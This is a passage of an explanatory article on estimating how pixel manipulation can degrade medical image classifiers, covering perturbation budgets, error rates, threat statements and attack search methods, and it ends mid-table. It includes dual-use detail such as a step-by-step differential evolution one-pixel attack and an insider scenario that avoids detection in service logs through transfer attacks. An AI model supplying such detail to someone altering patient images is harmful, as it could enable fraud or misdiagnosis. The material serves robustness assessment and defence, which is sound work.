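# Estimating how far pixel manipulation can degrade AI classifiers of medical images

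## What is being estimated

Medical image classifiers are programs that assign an X-ray, scan or skin photograph to a diagnostic category, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or no finding. Most are deep neural networks, which learn to link images to diagnoses from large sets of labelled images. A classifier's answer can change when someone alters an image so slightly that a doctor would still read it the same way, and sometimes altering a single pixel is enough. A faulty detector or a corrupted file can have a similar effect by accident. Estimating how far pixel manipulation can degrade a classifier means working out how many of its correct diagnoses a given amount of change can overturn, and how often changes of that kind would overturn them by chance.

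Research on attacking medical image classifiers dates from April 2018. That month, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, attacked networks for skin lesions and brain scans, to their knowledge the first such work in medical imaging. Also that month, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, reduced the accuracy of classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma from 88 to 95% to 0% in all cases. Their journal paper on the subject followed in 2019.

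### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Programs often rescale these values to between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest step between two shades 1/255, or about 0.004. Colour images have three numbers per pixel.

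The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. CheXNet, the chest X-ray network used as the example in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), has 121 layers. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the diagnosis. If there are only two categories, this amounts to comparing one score with a threshold. The diagnosis changes whenever the score crosses that threshold, whether or not anatomy caused the change in score.

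An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier gets it wrong although the correct diagnosis has not changed. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write this as

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y, \quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

where x is the original image, δ the change, f the classifier, y the correct diagnosis and d a measure of distance between two images. The last condition stands in for "the correct diagnosis has not changed", and it is an imperfect stand-in. Someone who paints a tumour out of a scan also changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is then a fair reading of the new picture. As Dong and colleagues note, the telling region of a medical image often covers only a few pixels, so a limit that looks strict by the count of pixels could in principle leave room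 to erase the finding itself.

### Two kinds of budget

The perturbation budget is the limit on permitted changes to an image, and it comes in two kinds. A whole-image attack may change every pixel, each by at most a small amount ε (an L-infinity limit). A few-pixel attack may change at most a small number k of pixels, each by any amount (an L0 limit). Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) drew this contrast in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, where they reduced the few-pixel budget to a single pixel.

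An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A whole-image budget allows any image in a small cube around that point, whereas a one-pixel budget allows any image on a set of lines through it, one along each axis, running from black to white. With two pixels, the lines become planes. Neither region contains the other, so a classifier that is safe in one may not be safe in the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) likewise notes that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

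Medical studies have used both kinds of budget. Finlayson and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.02 of the range, about five grey levels out of 255. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) reports attacks that changed a single coloured pixel to mislead a classifier that sorts tissue images into those with dividing cells and normal ones. The evidence for the few-pixel budget is weaker. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 studies from all fields and found the methods uneven and the range of datasets narrow. Image size also matters. Su and colleagues could change the label of 68.36% of test pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels, but only 16.04% of pictures measuring 227 by 227. The networks and the subjects of the pictures also differed, so the gap cannot all be due to size, but a one-pixel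 result on very small pictures is poor evidence about a full-size X-ray.

### Why small changes are enough

The simplest classifier shows how both budgets do their work. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by one weight, adds everything up, and reports disease if the total is above a threshold. If pixel i changes by δᵢ, the score moves by exactly

$$w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n$$

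An attacker with a whole-image budget should move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the small effects add. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the result: the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With 50,176 pixels, an average weight of 0.001 and a change of one grey level,

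$$50{,}176 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.20$$

An attacker who can change only one pixel should instead choose the one with the largest weight. If that weight is 0.05, fifty times the average, moving the pixel from one end of its range to the other shifts the score by 0.05.

An attack changes the diagnosis only if the shift it produces is larger than the margin, which is the image's distance from the threshold. Both attacks change a diagnosis with a margin of 0.04. At a margin of 0.12, the whole-image attack still changes the diagnosis but the one-pixel attack does not, though altering three pixels with the same weight as the first would be enough. These are the largest possible shifts, and on a real image they may be somewhat smaller because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. If the average weight stays the same, doubling the number of pixels doubles the whole-image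 shift, while the one-pixel shift depends only on how much weight the classifier places on a single pixel.

Deep networks are not linear, which limits how far the example applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested whether they behave linearly close to an image, and found that the directions attacks follow are unusually non-linear, more so than random directions. Other explanations do not assume local linearity. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue from geometry that a network of any depth that separates m classes should be vulnerable to changes in roughly m input values, which is very few for a two-way diagnosis.

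The most informative experiment on medical images is in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026). The team altered training images so that a network misread them, relabelled each image with the wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels. When tested on untouched images with their true labels, the new network reached 81.62% accuracy on a pneumonia task where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on a nine-class tissue task where guessing gives 11%. It can only have learned from the faint patterns added by the alterations. Ordinary training picks up such patterns because they predict the diagnosis, but a tiny change can reverse them. On all five datasets in the study, conventionally trained networks were at most 0.04% accurate when every pixel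 could change by four grey levels. The images were only 32 pixels square, and the study leaves larger ones to future work.

### Three error rates

For a fixed perturbation budget, three different numbers can describe the damage to a classifier's performance on the test images it gets right before manipulation, and they are easy to confuse.

The attack success rate is the share of those images for which a particular attack (a search procedure) produces an error. It depends on the attack as well as the classifier, so a better search or a longer run can raise it while the classifier stays the same. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images still classified correctly after the attack. It equals clean accuracy (the share correct with no attack) multiplied by one minus the success rate. Some papers define the success rate differently. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical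 models, uses the percentage of all inputs misclassified after the attack. By that definition, an attack that did nothing would score 20% against a classifier with 80% clean accuracy.

The worst-case error rate is the share of initially correct images for which at least one change within the budget causes an error, whether or not anyone has found that change. Security arguments depend on this rate, but usually nobody can compute it. Trying every change is feasible if only one greyscale pixel can be altered, since 50,176 positions and 255 alternative shades give about 12.8 million altered versions of an image. With two pixels, there are about 80 trillion. For whole-image budgets, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) classes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation required can grow extremely fast with network size.

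The random-fault error rate is the probability that a change drawn at random from a stated distribution causes an error, averaged over the images. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes whether an adversarial example exists within the budget from how likely a random change is to produce one. That likelihood is defined only for a specified distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that the distribution is rarely known in practice.

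A fixed order holds between these rates. For image i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if not, let Wᵢ be 1 if any harmful change exists and 0 if not, and let Rᵢ be the probability that a random fault does harm. If no harmful change exists, the attack cannot have found one and a random draw cannot hit one, so all three are zero. If one does exist, Wᵢ is 1, and neither of the others can be larger than 1. Hence

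$$A_i \leq W_i \quad \text{and} \quad R_i \leq W_i$$

for every image, and therefore for the averages. The argument needs the same classifier, images and budget throughout, and a fault distribution that never leaves the budget. Attack success and random-fault error have no fixed order between themselves. A feeble attack can miss errors that random sampling stumbles on, in which case the tester should count those as attack successes too.

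Worst-case changes can do far more damage than random faults. Suppose the linear classifier described earlier scores an image with a margin of 0.04, and the one heavy pixel is white, so that darkening it lowers the score. Darkening it by more than four fifths of the range overturns the diagnosis, so under a one-pixel budget the image counts as a full error in the worst-case error rate. A fault that resets one random pixel to a random shade has a 1 in 50,176 chance of hitting the heavy pixel and a 1 in 5 chance of then making it dark enough, so it overturns the diagnosis about once in 250,000 times. Whole-image noise is similarly harmless here because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, the expected effect of zero-mean noise on the score is zero. If all the weights were of size 0.001 and each pixel moved one grey level up or down at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.0009,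 roughly 220 times less than the 0.20 shift an attacker could cause.

Real networks show a similar gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested an ordinary network on small everyday photographs. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, it kept its correct answers with an average probability of 97.64%, while a suite of strong attacks left it with no correct answers. These were separate tests, so the comparison shows only the scale of the gap. Raising the noise limit to 0.12 lowered the average probability to 47.07%, so a random-fault figure means little unless the distribution of the faults is also given.

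Attacks can therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. Certificates give an upper bound. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given image. If certificates cover 70% of the initially correct images, the worst-case error rate is at most 30%.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, could check such a bracket against the exact answer. For some small networks that read handwritten digits, their method determined whether a manipulation within the budget could cause an error on each test image. With a whole-image budget of 0.1, one network misread 4.11% of test images under a standard attack, the best earlier proofs allowed up to 5.82%, and the exact answer was 4.38%. These figures include the 1.89% that the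 network misread without manipulation. Among the images it initially read correctly, the figures are roughly 2.3%, 4.0% and 2.5%. For a network trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, the attack fell much further short, producing 39.22% when the exact answer was 48.98%. Diagnostic networks are usually far larger, so an assessor will normally have to report the bracket.

### What an average hides

Even an exact rate is an average, and the damage can vary widely around it across images, diseases, models and training runs. That spread is called performance variability here. A random-fault error rate of 10% could mean that every patient's image has a one-in-ten chance of being misread, or that one image in ten is always misread and the rest never are.

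Models with similar clean accuracy can lose quite different amounts of it under attack. Paschali and colleagues compared two skin-lesion networks that scored 81.0% and 80.0% on clean images and, averaged over several attacks, 63.3% and 56.4% on altered ones. The loss also varies by disease. When Finlayson and colleagues used one network to create altered images and tested them on a separately trained network, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lung and 37.9% for melanoma. Accuracy fell to zero for all three when the attack used full knowledge of the target network.

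Some apparent differences may come from how the classifiers were tested. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) reports a collapsed-lung classifier that still scored 80.5% when every pixel could change by 0.32, nearly a third of the range. Finlayson and colleagues had already reduced a network of the same basic design, on images from the same collection, to 0% with a limit one-sixteenth as large. Wasserman's higher score is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a robust classifier.

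Robustness can also vary between training runs, because each starts from different random numbers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a certificate of robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Medical networks may not vary by the same amount, but a hospital whose supplier retrains a classifier has no good reason to assume that the old robustness figure applies to the new version.

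## Deciding who could alter an image, where and why

A classifier's error rate applies only to the perturbation budget used in the test, so a tester who chooses the budget after seeing the results can make the same classifier look safe or dangerous. Writing a short threat statement before testing prevents this. The statement specifies who or what might change an image, the motive, where in the imaging chain the change happens, what the actor knows about the model, how many queries the actor can make, what change is permitted and what error the actor seeks.

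The motive for altering an image determines which error to measure, and the error determines which images to test. If the worry is a missed collapsed lung, the calculation should include only images that show a collapsed lung and that the classifier reads correctly. The attacker's knowledge of the model determines whether the test should be white-box or black-box. When that knowledge is uncertain, white-box is the cautious choice, because someone who has the model's internals can also do whatever an outsider can. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most successful medical classifiers adapt one of a small set of public networks, and that peer review encourages developers to publish the design. Both are reasons to expect attackers to know a good deal about the model.

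Black-box attackers learn by querying the model, submitting one image and receiving one answer each time, so the number of queries matters. At one query per second, trying all 12.8 million one-pixel versions of a 224 by 224 image would take about 148 days, while 10,000 queries would take less than three hours. The limit on pixel changes needs to specify which version of the image it applies to, as well as the size of the change, because five pixels in the small image the network receives may correspond to hundreds in the X-ray in the hospital's archive.

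### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues based their argument mainly on financial incentives. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite one estimate of up to $272 billion in medical fraud in 2011. Insurers often demand a particular test result before they pay a claim, and the team expected them to start demanding confirmation from an algorithm too. Anyone who could manipulate the algorithm's output could then influence whether a claim was paid. Their cases are hypothetical but build on existing incentives.

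American dermatology practices earn more when they perform more procedures. One Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might guard against such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm, from a photograph, that surgery is necessary. A dishonest practice could then alter its photographs so that the classifier always approved surgery. If it altered only photographs of borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, a human auditor would have little chance of noticing.

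An insurer has the opposite incentive. If the rules obliged it to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could alter mildly positive images so that the classifier labelled them healthy. A drug company might alter chest scans so that software measuring tumours indicated a successful trial; one study put median revenue from a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. Chest X-rays could attract fraud in either direction, since a positive result often justifies a biopsy, a further scan or surgery that somebody must pay for.

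Someone able to alter an X-ray may have easier ways to cheat or do harm, such as swapping it for another patient's, deleting it or rewriting the report. Finlayson and colleagues argue that swapping can be detected, because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software can compare a new image with the same patient's earlier ones and look for images that have been submitted before. A swapped image may fail those checks, but one with slightly altered pixels still matches the right patient. A dishonest clinic could alter images without breaking into any system, because it takes the photographs itself and is entitled to submit them.

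This answer is convincing for fraud that has to survive repeated audits, provided that someone runs the identity checks. It is much less convincing for an outsider who wants to injure patients or extort money, because deleting images or locking the archive requires no knowledge of the classifier. Extortion by locking systems is already common. Keen, in *Radiology vs. ransomware*, reports FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. In the European Union, ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the 2024 incidents that disrupted patient care. A threat statement about subtle pixel changes should therefore explain what the attacker gains from subtlety.

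### From detector to reader

A digital chest X-ray starts at the detector, a flat grid of elements that each measure how much radiation arrives. The few people who can interfere at this stage are those who can touch the machine or maintain its software. Physical access alone may be enough for an attack. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an ophthalmologist could fix a patterned patch to a camera lens so that every photograph is classified as diseased. They tested patches by pasting them into digital images, not by using a real lens. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less when the attacker knew the network, and to below 10% when the attacker had only a separately trained copy. Patches made from genuine images of the desired diagnosis left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. A patch can change many neighbouring pixels by any amount, so a threat statement that includes one should give its size and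 position.

The image then goes to the modality workstation, the computer attached to the imaging machine (a "modality" is a type of imaging). Radiographers crop and adjust images there, and service engineers can log in to maintain the system. Some machines also use AI to reconstruct the picture. No one intends this to deceive, but Keen notes that it can add or remove artefacts.

The workstation sends the image to the archive, usually called PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Administrators, the supplier's service staff and connected programs may be able to replace or edit files there, depending on the rights the hospital has granted them. A change in the archive reaches everyone who opens the image afterwards.

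The AI service then fetches a copy of the image, prepares it for the classifier and returns a diagnosis. If the service runs on a supplier's cloud, the supplier's staff could also alter the image. Hardner (2026), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, relays a warning from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) that outside cloud and AI products may create a single point of failure. Someone who altered images at a shared supplier could affect several hospitals.

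The image reaches the reader, normally a radiologist, last. Changing the copy on the reader's screen cannot affect the classifier, but the reader may catch the classifier's mistake. If someone alters only the AI service's copy, the radiologist sees the original and can overrule the classifier. If someone alters the archive, the radiologist sees the same altered pixels, although a few changed pixels may not mislead a person. Some systems have no reader. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in April 2018 that it had approved the first computer vision algorithm able to diagnose without a clinician.

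### How processing weakens a change

Between the detector and the network, software usually resizes the image and reduces its range of shades, and sometimes compresses it. Each step can weaken or erase an alteration. The order and settings differ between sites, so the threat statement should record them.

Resizing has the largest effect on few-pixel attacks. Suppose the archive holds an X-ray of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels and the network takes 224 by 224. Each pixel of the network's input then stands for a block of 10 by 10 stored pixels. If the software averages each block, turning one stored pixel from black to white moves the input pixel by only

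$$\frac{255}{100} = 2.55 \text{ grey levels}$$

and an attacker who wants to turn the input pixel fully white must whiten all 100. Some software instead keeps one stored pixel from each block and discards the rest. A single altered pixel then has its full effect if it sits in a kept position, which is true of one pixel in a hundred, and no effect otherwise. A whole-image change passes through averaging intact if all the pixels in a block move the same way. If they move up and down at random, the typical change shrinks to a tenth.

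Windowing spreads a chosen range of stored values over the shades that the screen or network uses. Values below the range become black and values above it become white. X-ray files often hold 4,096 levels, while many classifiers take 256. If the window covers the full range, each shade covers 16 stored levels, so raising a pixel by three levels leaves its shade unchanged for 13 of every 16 starting values. If the window covers only 512 levels, each shade covers two, and the same change always alters the shade of a pixel well inside the window. Brightening a pixel that is already above the window has no effect on the input.

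Unlike lossless compression, lossy compression does not restore every pixel exactly. Ordinary JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by 64 numbers for patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds those numbers. At a medium quality setting, the rounding steps for a greyscale image range from 10 to 121. Changing one pixel by 255 levels moves each number by at most about 61. This change survives rounding in the coarser patterns but often not in the finest, so the altered pixel comes back as a blurred dot. Moving every pixel one level up or down at random typically moves each number by about 1, and rounding removes most of that.

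These calculations apply to changes made without regard to the processing, but an attacker who knows the processing settings can plan for them. Finlayson and colleagues point out that planning is easier in medical imaging because hospitals take images with standard positioning and exposure. An attack on a self-driving car, by contrast, has to work in changing light and from changing angles.

A change made at the detector or the workstation goes through all the processing that the site applies. A change made in the archive still goes through windowing and resizing, and also through compression if the archive compresses images when it sends them. Once the AI service has prepared the network's input, no further processing can weaken a change. The whole-image attacks of Finlayson and colleagues and the one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues altered this prepared input. Their success rates therefore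 apply directly only to someone who can alter the input at that point, and an assessor who cites them for an intruder in the archive needs to show that the change would survive the later processing.

### Evidence that people could gain access

In November 2026, a security flaw in IntelePACS, an archive made by Intelerad Medical Systems, became the subject of a Class 2 recall, the middle of the FDA's three classes. According to Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026), attackers could take over administrators' sessions, lock out legitimate users, and modify or delete the data in a study (the images and records from one examination). Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. This short news summary does not distinguish pixel values from the text stored with them, such as the patient's name. A hospital that uses the product should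 check the recall notice for the affected versions and exact wording before treating the flaw as evidence that someone could alter pixels.

Other products have had similar weaknesses. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) covered 40 units of a GE HealthCare program that displays medical images, including mammograms. Exposed login details could allow an unauthorised person to manipulate data or make the system unavailable. Another FDA notice listed four GE products, including a PACS, whose service logins could let a malicious person manipulate patient data. SecurityWeek reported a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers could modify records on older versions of Orthanc, an open-source server for medical images.

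An assessor could cite some security notices as evidence of possible access to the imaging chain, but not as evidence that an intruder could edit pixels. JVN (2026), a Japanese database of software flaws, listed vulnerabilities on 4 November that let attackers run their own code on a management program for INFINITT Healthcare's PACS. Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare recalls certain CT systems due to 'security vulnerability'* describes a potential flaw in a server that works with certain CT scanners.

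Professional bodies treat access as a current risk. ACR and SIIM published joint cybersecurity guidelines in 2025, and four of the people who wrote them presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* explains that the guidelines replace a 2019 practice standard. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, which describes the guidelines, lists data integrity among the things at risk, alongside patient safety and continuity of service. The speakers' recommendations at the 2026 meeting included changing access rights whenever staff change, monitoring audit logs closely and adding a right to see suppliers' logs to contracts. The logs also help an assessor fill in the "actor" entry, since they identify the people and programs that can edit images.

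Insiders should be listed separately among those who could alter an image. Health Imaging's *Medical imaging group calls for PACS security checks* reports that MITA, a trade group for makers of imaging equipment, advised including insider threats in a hospital's security programme. MITA also referred device owners to the disclosure statement that manufacturers supply with each device, which describes its security controls in a standard form.

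None of this shows how often anyone alters a medical image. The FDA's 2026 Centricity notice and the Yesil Science account both describe what an intruder could do, but neither reports that one changed a patient's image. Keen reports that Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, told the 2026 meeting that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically". Chen added that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without the data. A threat statement can reasonably start from the assumption that some people have access, but it should not give a probability of attack.

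### Changes that nobody intends

Faults need separate threat statements because nobody is choosing the most damaging pixel. The assessor leaves the entries for motive, knowledge and queries empty, and instead needs to know how the fault arises, how often it occurs, and which pixels it is likely to affect.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS* (2014) describes an earlier fault in IntelePACS that could pass unnoticed. The archive could sometimes store an image file with part of the data missing, and Intelerad's viewing program would still open the file and tell the user that it was complete. Intelerad planned to install new software and then audit each customer's entire archive for damaged images. A radiologist might notice that part of a picture was missing, but a classifier that accepts any file of the right format would return a diagnosis anyway. A truncated file can lose far more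 than a few pixels, so an estimate based on single-pixel faults would not cover it.

Individual elements of a detector can also fail. A dead element always gives the lowest reading, and a stuck one gives the same reading whatever reaches it. Detector software usually keeps a map of known bad elements and fills each one in from its neighbours. A fault therefore matters most before someone adds it to the map, when it affects the same place in every image the machine takes.

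### Two completed threat statements

The statements below assume a classifier that checks X-rays for a collapsed lung. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels, which the AI service produces by averaging blocks of pixels in a stored 2,240 by 2,240 X-ray. The intensity window covers the full range of stored values, and the archive uses lossless compression. Assessors should replace the assumed query limit and pixel budgets with local values.

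| Entry | Insider alters a chest X-ray | Stuck detector pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A contractor with editing rights in the archive, working secretly for an insurer | None; one detector element fails |
| Motive | Fewer follow-up scans and procedures for the insurer to pay for | None |
| Point in the chain | The archive, before the AI service fetches the image | The detector |
| Knowledge of the model | Black-box: sees the scores and knows how the service prepares images | None |
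| Queries | Up to 10,000 per image | None |
| Permitted change | Up to five input pixels, each to any shade | One stored pixel, fixed at black or white, equally likely to be anywhere |
| Error sought | A collapsed lung reads as no finding | Any change from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one |

The insider's five input pixels correspond to 500 stored pixels, about 0.01% of the X-ray. On a detector 43 cm wide, each altered block would be about 2 mm across, and a radiologist who looked closely might see five odd specks. The attack therefore works best where the classifier's answer takes effect before anyone examines the image, for instance where "no finding" sends an X-ray to the back of the queue. A radiologist should confirm that the altered test images still show the collapsed lung. Submitting thousands of versions of one X-ray would be easy to spot in the service's logs. An insider might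 avoid this by developing the attack on a separate model and relying on it to transfer to the target classifier, so a test that allows only direct queries could miss part of the threat.

The stuck pixel is a much smaller change than the usual one-pixel attack. After averaging, it moves one input pixel by at most 2.55 grey levels. In the linear example above, even if it fell on the pixel with the heaviest weight, it would shift the score by about 0.0005, one-eightieth of the shift needed to overturn a diagnosis with a margin of 0.04. If the service kept one stored pixel per block instead of averaging, 99 of every 100 stuck pixels would have no effect. The other would have its full effect on every X-ray from that machine until someone corrected the fault. Any resulting errors would cluster at one hospital, so the separate estimate below of the chance of error from random faults should not treat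 patients X-rayed on the same machine as independent.

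## Searching for pixel changes that mislead a classifier

To test a classifier against an attacker, the assessor looks for pixel changes that the threat statement allows and that turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A poor search finds few of these changes and makes a fragile classifier look robust. The choice of search method depends on how many pixels may change, whether the assessor can see inside the model, and how much computing time the assessor has.

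### Trying every change

Exhaustive search tries every permitted change, so unlike the faster methods, it can show that no harmful change exists within the budget. A single-pixel change to a 224 by 224 greyscale image has about 12.8 million possible combinations of position and value. At 1,000 images a second, trying them all takes about 3.6 hours per image, or 74 days for a test set of 500 images. A colour pixel has 256 × 256 × 256 possible values, which raises the total to about 842 billion combinations and the search time to nearly 27 years per image.

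A tester can save most of this time by trying only the extremes. In a linear classifier, the most damaging value for a pixel is always black or white, because the score rises or falls steadily with brightness. Trying both at every position takes 100,352 trials, or less than two minutes. In colour, the extremes are the eight combinations of red, green and blue in which each is either off or full, and trying them all takes under seven minutes. Any error this shortcut finds is real, but it cannot show that an image is safe, because a deep network might misread an image when a pixel turns mid-grey but not when it turns black or white. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* gives some reason to expect that extreme values cause most errors, since its attack could use any colour but settled on pure yellow, one of the eight, 2,214 times.

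In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) simplified a medical imaging task so that they could test every one-pixel change. The original task was to find the position of surgical instruments in X-rays. They replaced the instrument with a straight line in a black-and-white drawing and trained networks to classify whether the line's angle lay between 0 and 40 degrees. A black-and-white pixel can only flip, so a drawing of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 one-pixel versions. The team built 15 sets of drawings, with different image sizes and steps between angles, and trained five small networks on every possible drawing in each set. All 75 networks classified every drawing in their set correctly. The team then flipped the pixels of every drawing one at a time, which for the largest set produced about 70 million altered images per network.

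All 75 networks classified every legitimate image correctly, but flipping a single pixel could make each of them err. The errors occurred only in drawings whose angle was close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes. Most of the flips that caused errors were some distance from the line, so they did not make the angle harder to read.

The share of flips that caused an error fell as the drawings grew. Large drawings may still have been vulnerable as often as small ones, because they have more pixels to flip and one harmful flip is enough. The rates are weak evidence about real scans, which have many shades and far more complicated content.

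Exhaustive search is the right choice when the budget is one greyscale pixel and the test set is small. With a larger budget or test set, the tester can still use it to check a faster method by running both on a few images with a one-pixel budget.

### Differential evolution

Su and colleagues used differential evolution for the original one-pixel attack, and Morshed and colleagues found that it is still the most common search method in one-pixel research. Differential evolution keeps a group of candidate changes and repeatedly combines them, retaining the combinations that do more damage. It is a black-box method, since it needs only the scores the classifier returns.

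Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used a simple version. Each candidate for a greyscale image is a list of three numbers: the pixel's column, its row and its new shade. A colour candidate has five numbers, and a two-pixel greyscale candidate has six. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 100 candidates at random, apply each to its own copy of the image, and record the classifier's confidence in the original diagnosis.
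2. For each of the 100, make a new candidate from three members of the group picked at random, using the formula below.
3. Test the new candidate. It replaces the old one if it leaves the classifier less confident in the original diagnosis. In a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong diagnosis, it must instead raise the confidence in that diagnosis.
4. Stop when the attack succeeds, or after 100 rounds.

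The formula for a new candidate v, made from existing candidates a, b and c, is

$$v = a + F(b - c)$$

where F sets the size of the step. Tsai and colleagues used 0.5. Suppose that a is (100, 50, 200), b is (140, 90, 240) and c is (120, 100, 40). The new candidate is then (110, 45, 300), and since no shade is brighter than 255, the program has to bring the last number back into range. At first the candidates are scattered across the image, so the differences between them are large and the search makes long jumps. As the survivors gather around a promising area, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

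This works only if small changes in a pixel's position or shade produce small changes in the classifier's confidence. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that the neighbours of a vulnerable pixel tend to be vulnerable too, which suits the method. Black-and-white drawings have no gradual changes in shade, and Kügler and colleagues report that this kind of optimisation did not work on theirs. The method also has no way to rank unsuccessful candidates, and so to direct the search, if the classifier returns a diagnosis without a confidence score.

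In the 2020 attack on breast tissue images, many searches stopped early because changing pixels barely changed the classifier's scores. The attack targeted a public IBM classifier that detects dividing cells in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each search began with 200 candidates, and the software stopped early if their scores were nearly equal. It stopped immediately after those first 200 in 80,520 of 80,725 attacks on normal images and in 1,594 of 5,343 attacks on images with dividing cells. The study excluded these attacks and reported success rates of 84% on normal images and 91% on images with dividing cells. With all the attacks included, the rates are 0.2% and 64%.

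The low figure for normal images is not evidence of safety, because most of the searches on them tried only 200 of the roughly 69 billion possible settings for one colour pixel in an image of that size. However, the study reported that using a stricter stopping threshold produced no more successes, so the scores may have been flat over most of the range.

### What a limited search can miss

With 100 initial candidates and 100 rounds of 100 new ones, the search by Tsai and colleagues tried at most 10,100 settings per image. Random trials offer a simple way to judge how thorough that is. If a share q of all settings causes an error, the probability that n random trials miss every one of them is

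$$(1-q)^n$$

For q = 1/10,000 and n = 10,100, this comes to about 0.36. On a 224 by 224 greyscale image, a share of 1 in 10,000 means about 1,285 harmful one-pixel settings, and the search would miss all of them more than a third of the time. If every test image had this share of harmful settings, the expected attack success rate would be 64%, although the worst-case error rate would be 100%.

With about 30,000 trials, the chance of missing every harmful setting would fall to 5%. Adding trials helps much less when harmful settings are rarer. If only 13 settings in the whole image cause an error, 10,100 random trials have a 99% chance of missing all of them.

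Differential evolution should find more errors than random trials when the classifier's scores guide it well, but the size of the advantage depends on the classifier. A tester can measure it by running both methods on the same images with the same number of queries. If they find similar numbers of errors, the scores gave the search little guidance, and a low success rate is better evidence that the search is weak than that the classifier is robust.

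### One, two and three pixels on medical images

Tsai and colleagues applied their search to five collections of medical images, all resized to 224 by 224 pixels. One held 10,015 colour photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, and another held 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina. The other three held chest X-rays. The first of these had 5,856 images labelled normal or pneumonia, the second had about 30,500 labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, and the third had 112,120 labelled with any combination of 14 diseases. The main classifier was ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, but they also tested DenseNet121, which has 121 layers, on the COVID-19 collection.

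They ran 100 attacks per category, except in the COVID-19 collection, where they attacked all 400 test images. An attack on a normal image succeeded if the classifier labelled it as any disease, and an attack on a diseased image succeeded only if the classifier labelled it "normal". The table gives the success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeeded, for the three collections on which they tried more than one budget.

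| Original diagnosis | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays: normal | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Pneumonia X-rays: pneumonia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retinal scans: normal | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Retinal scans: abnormal blood vessels | 0% | 0% | 1% |
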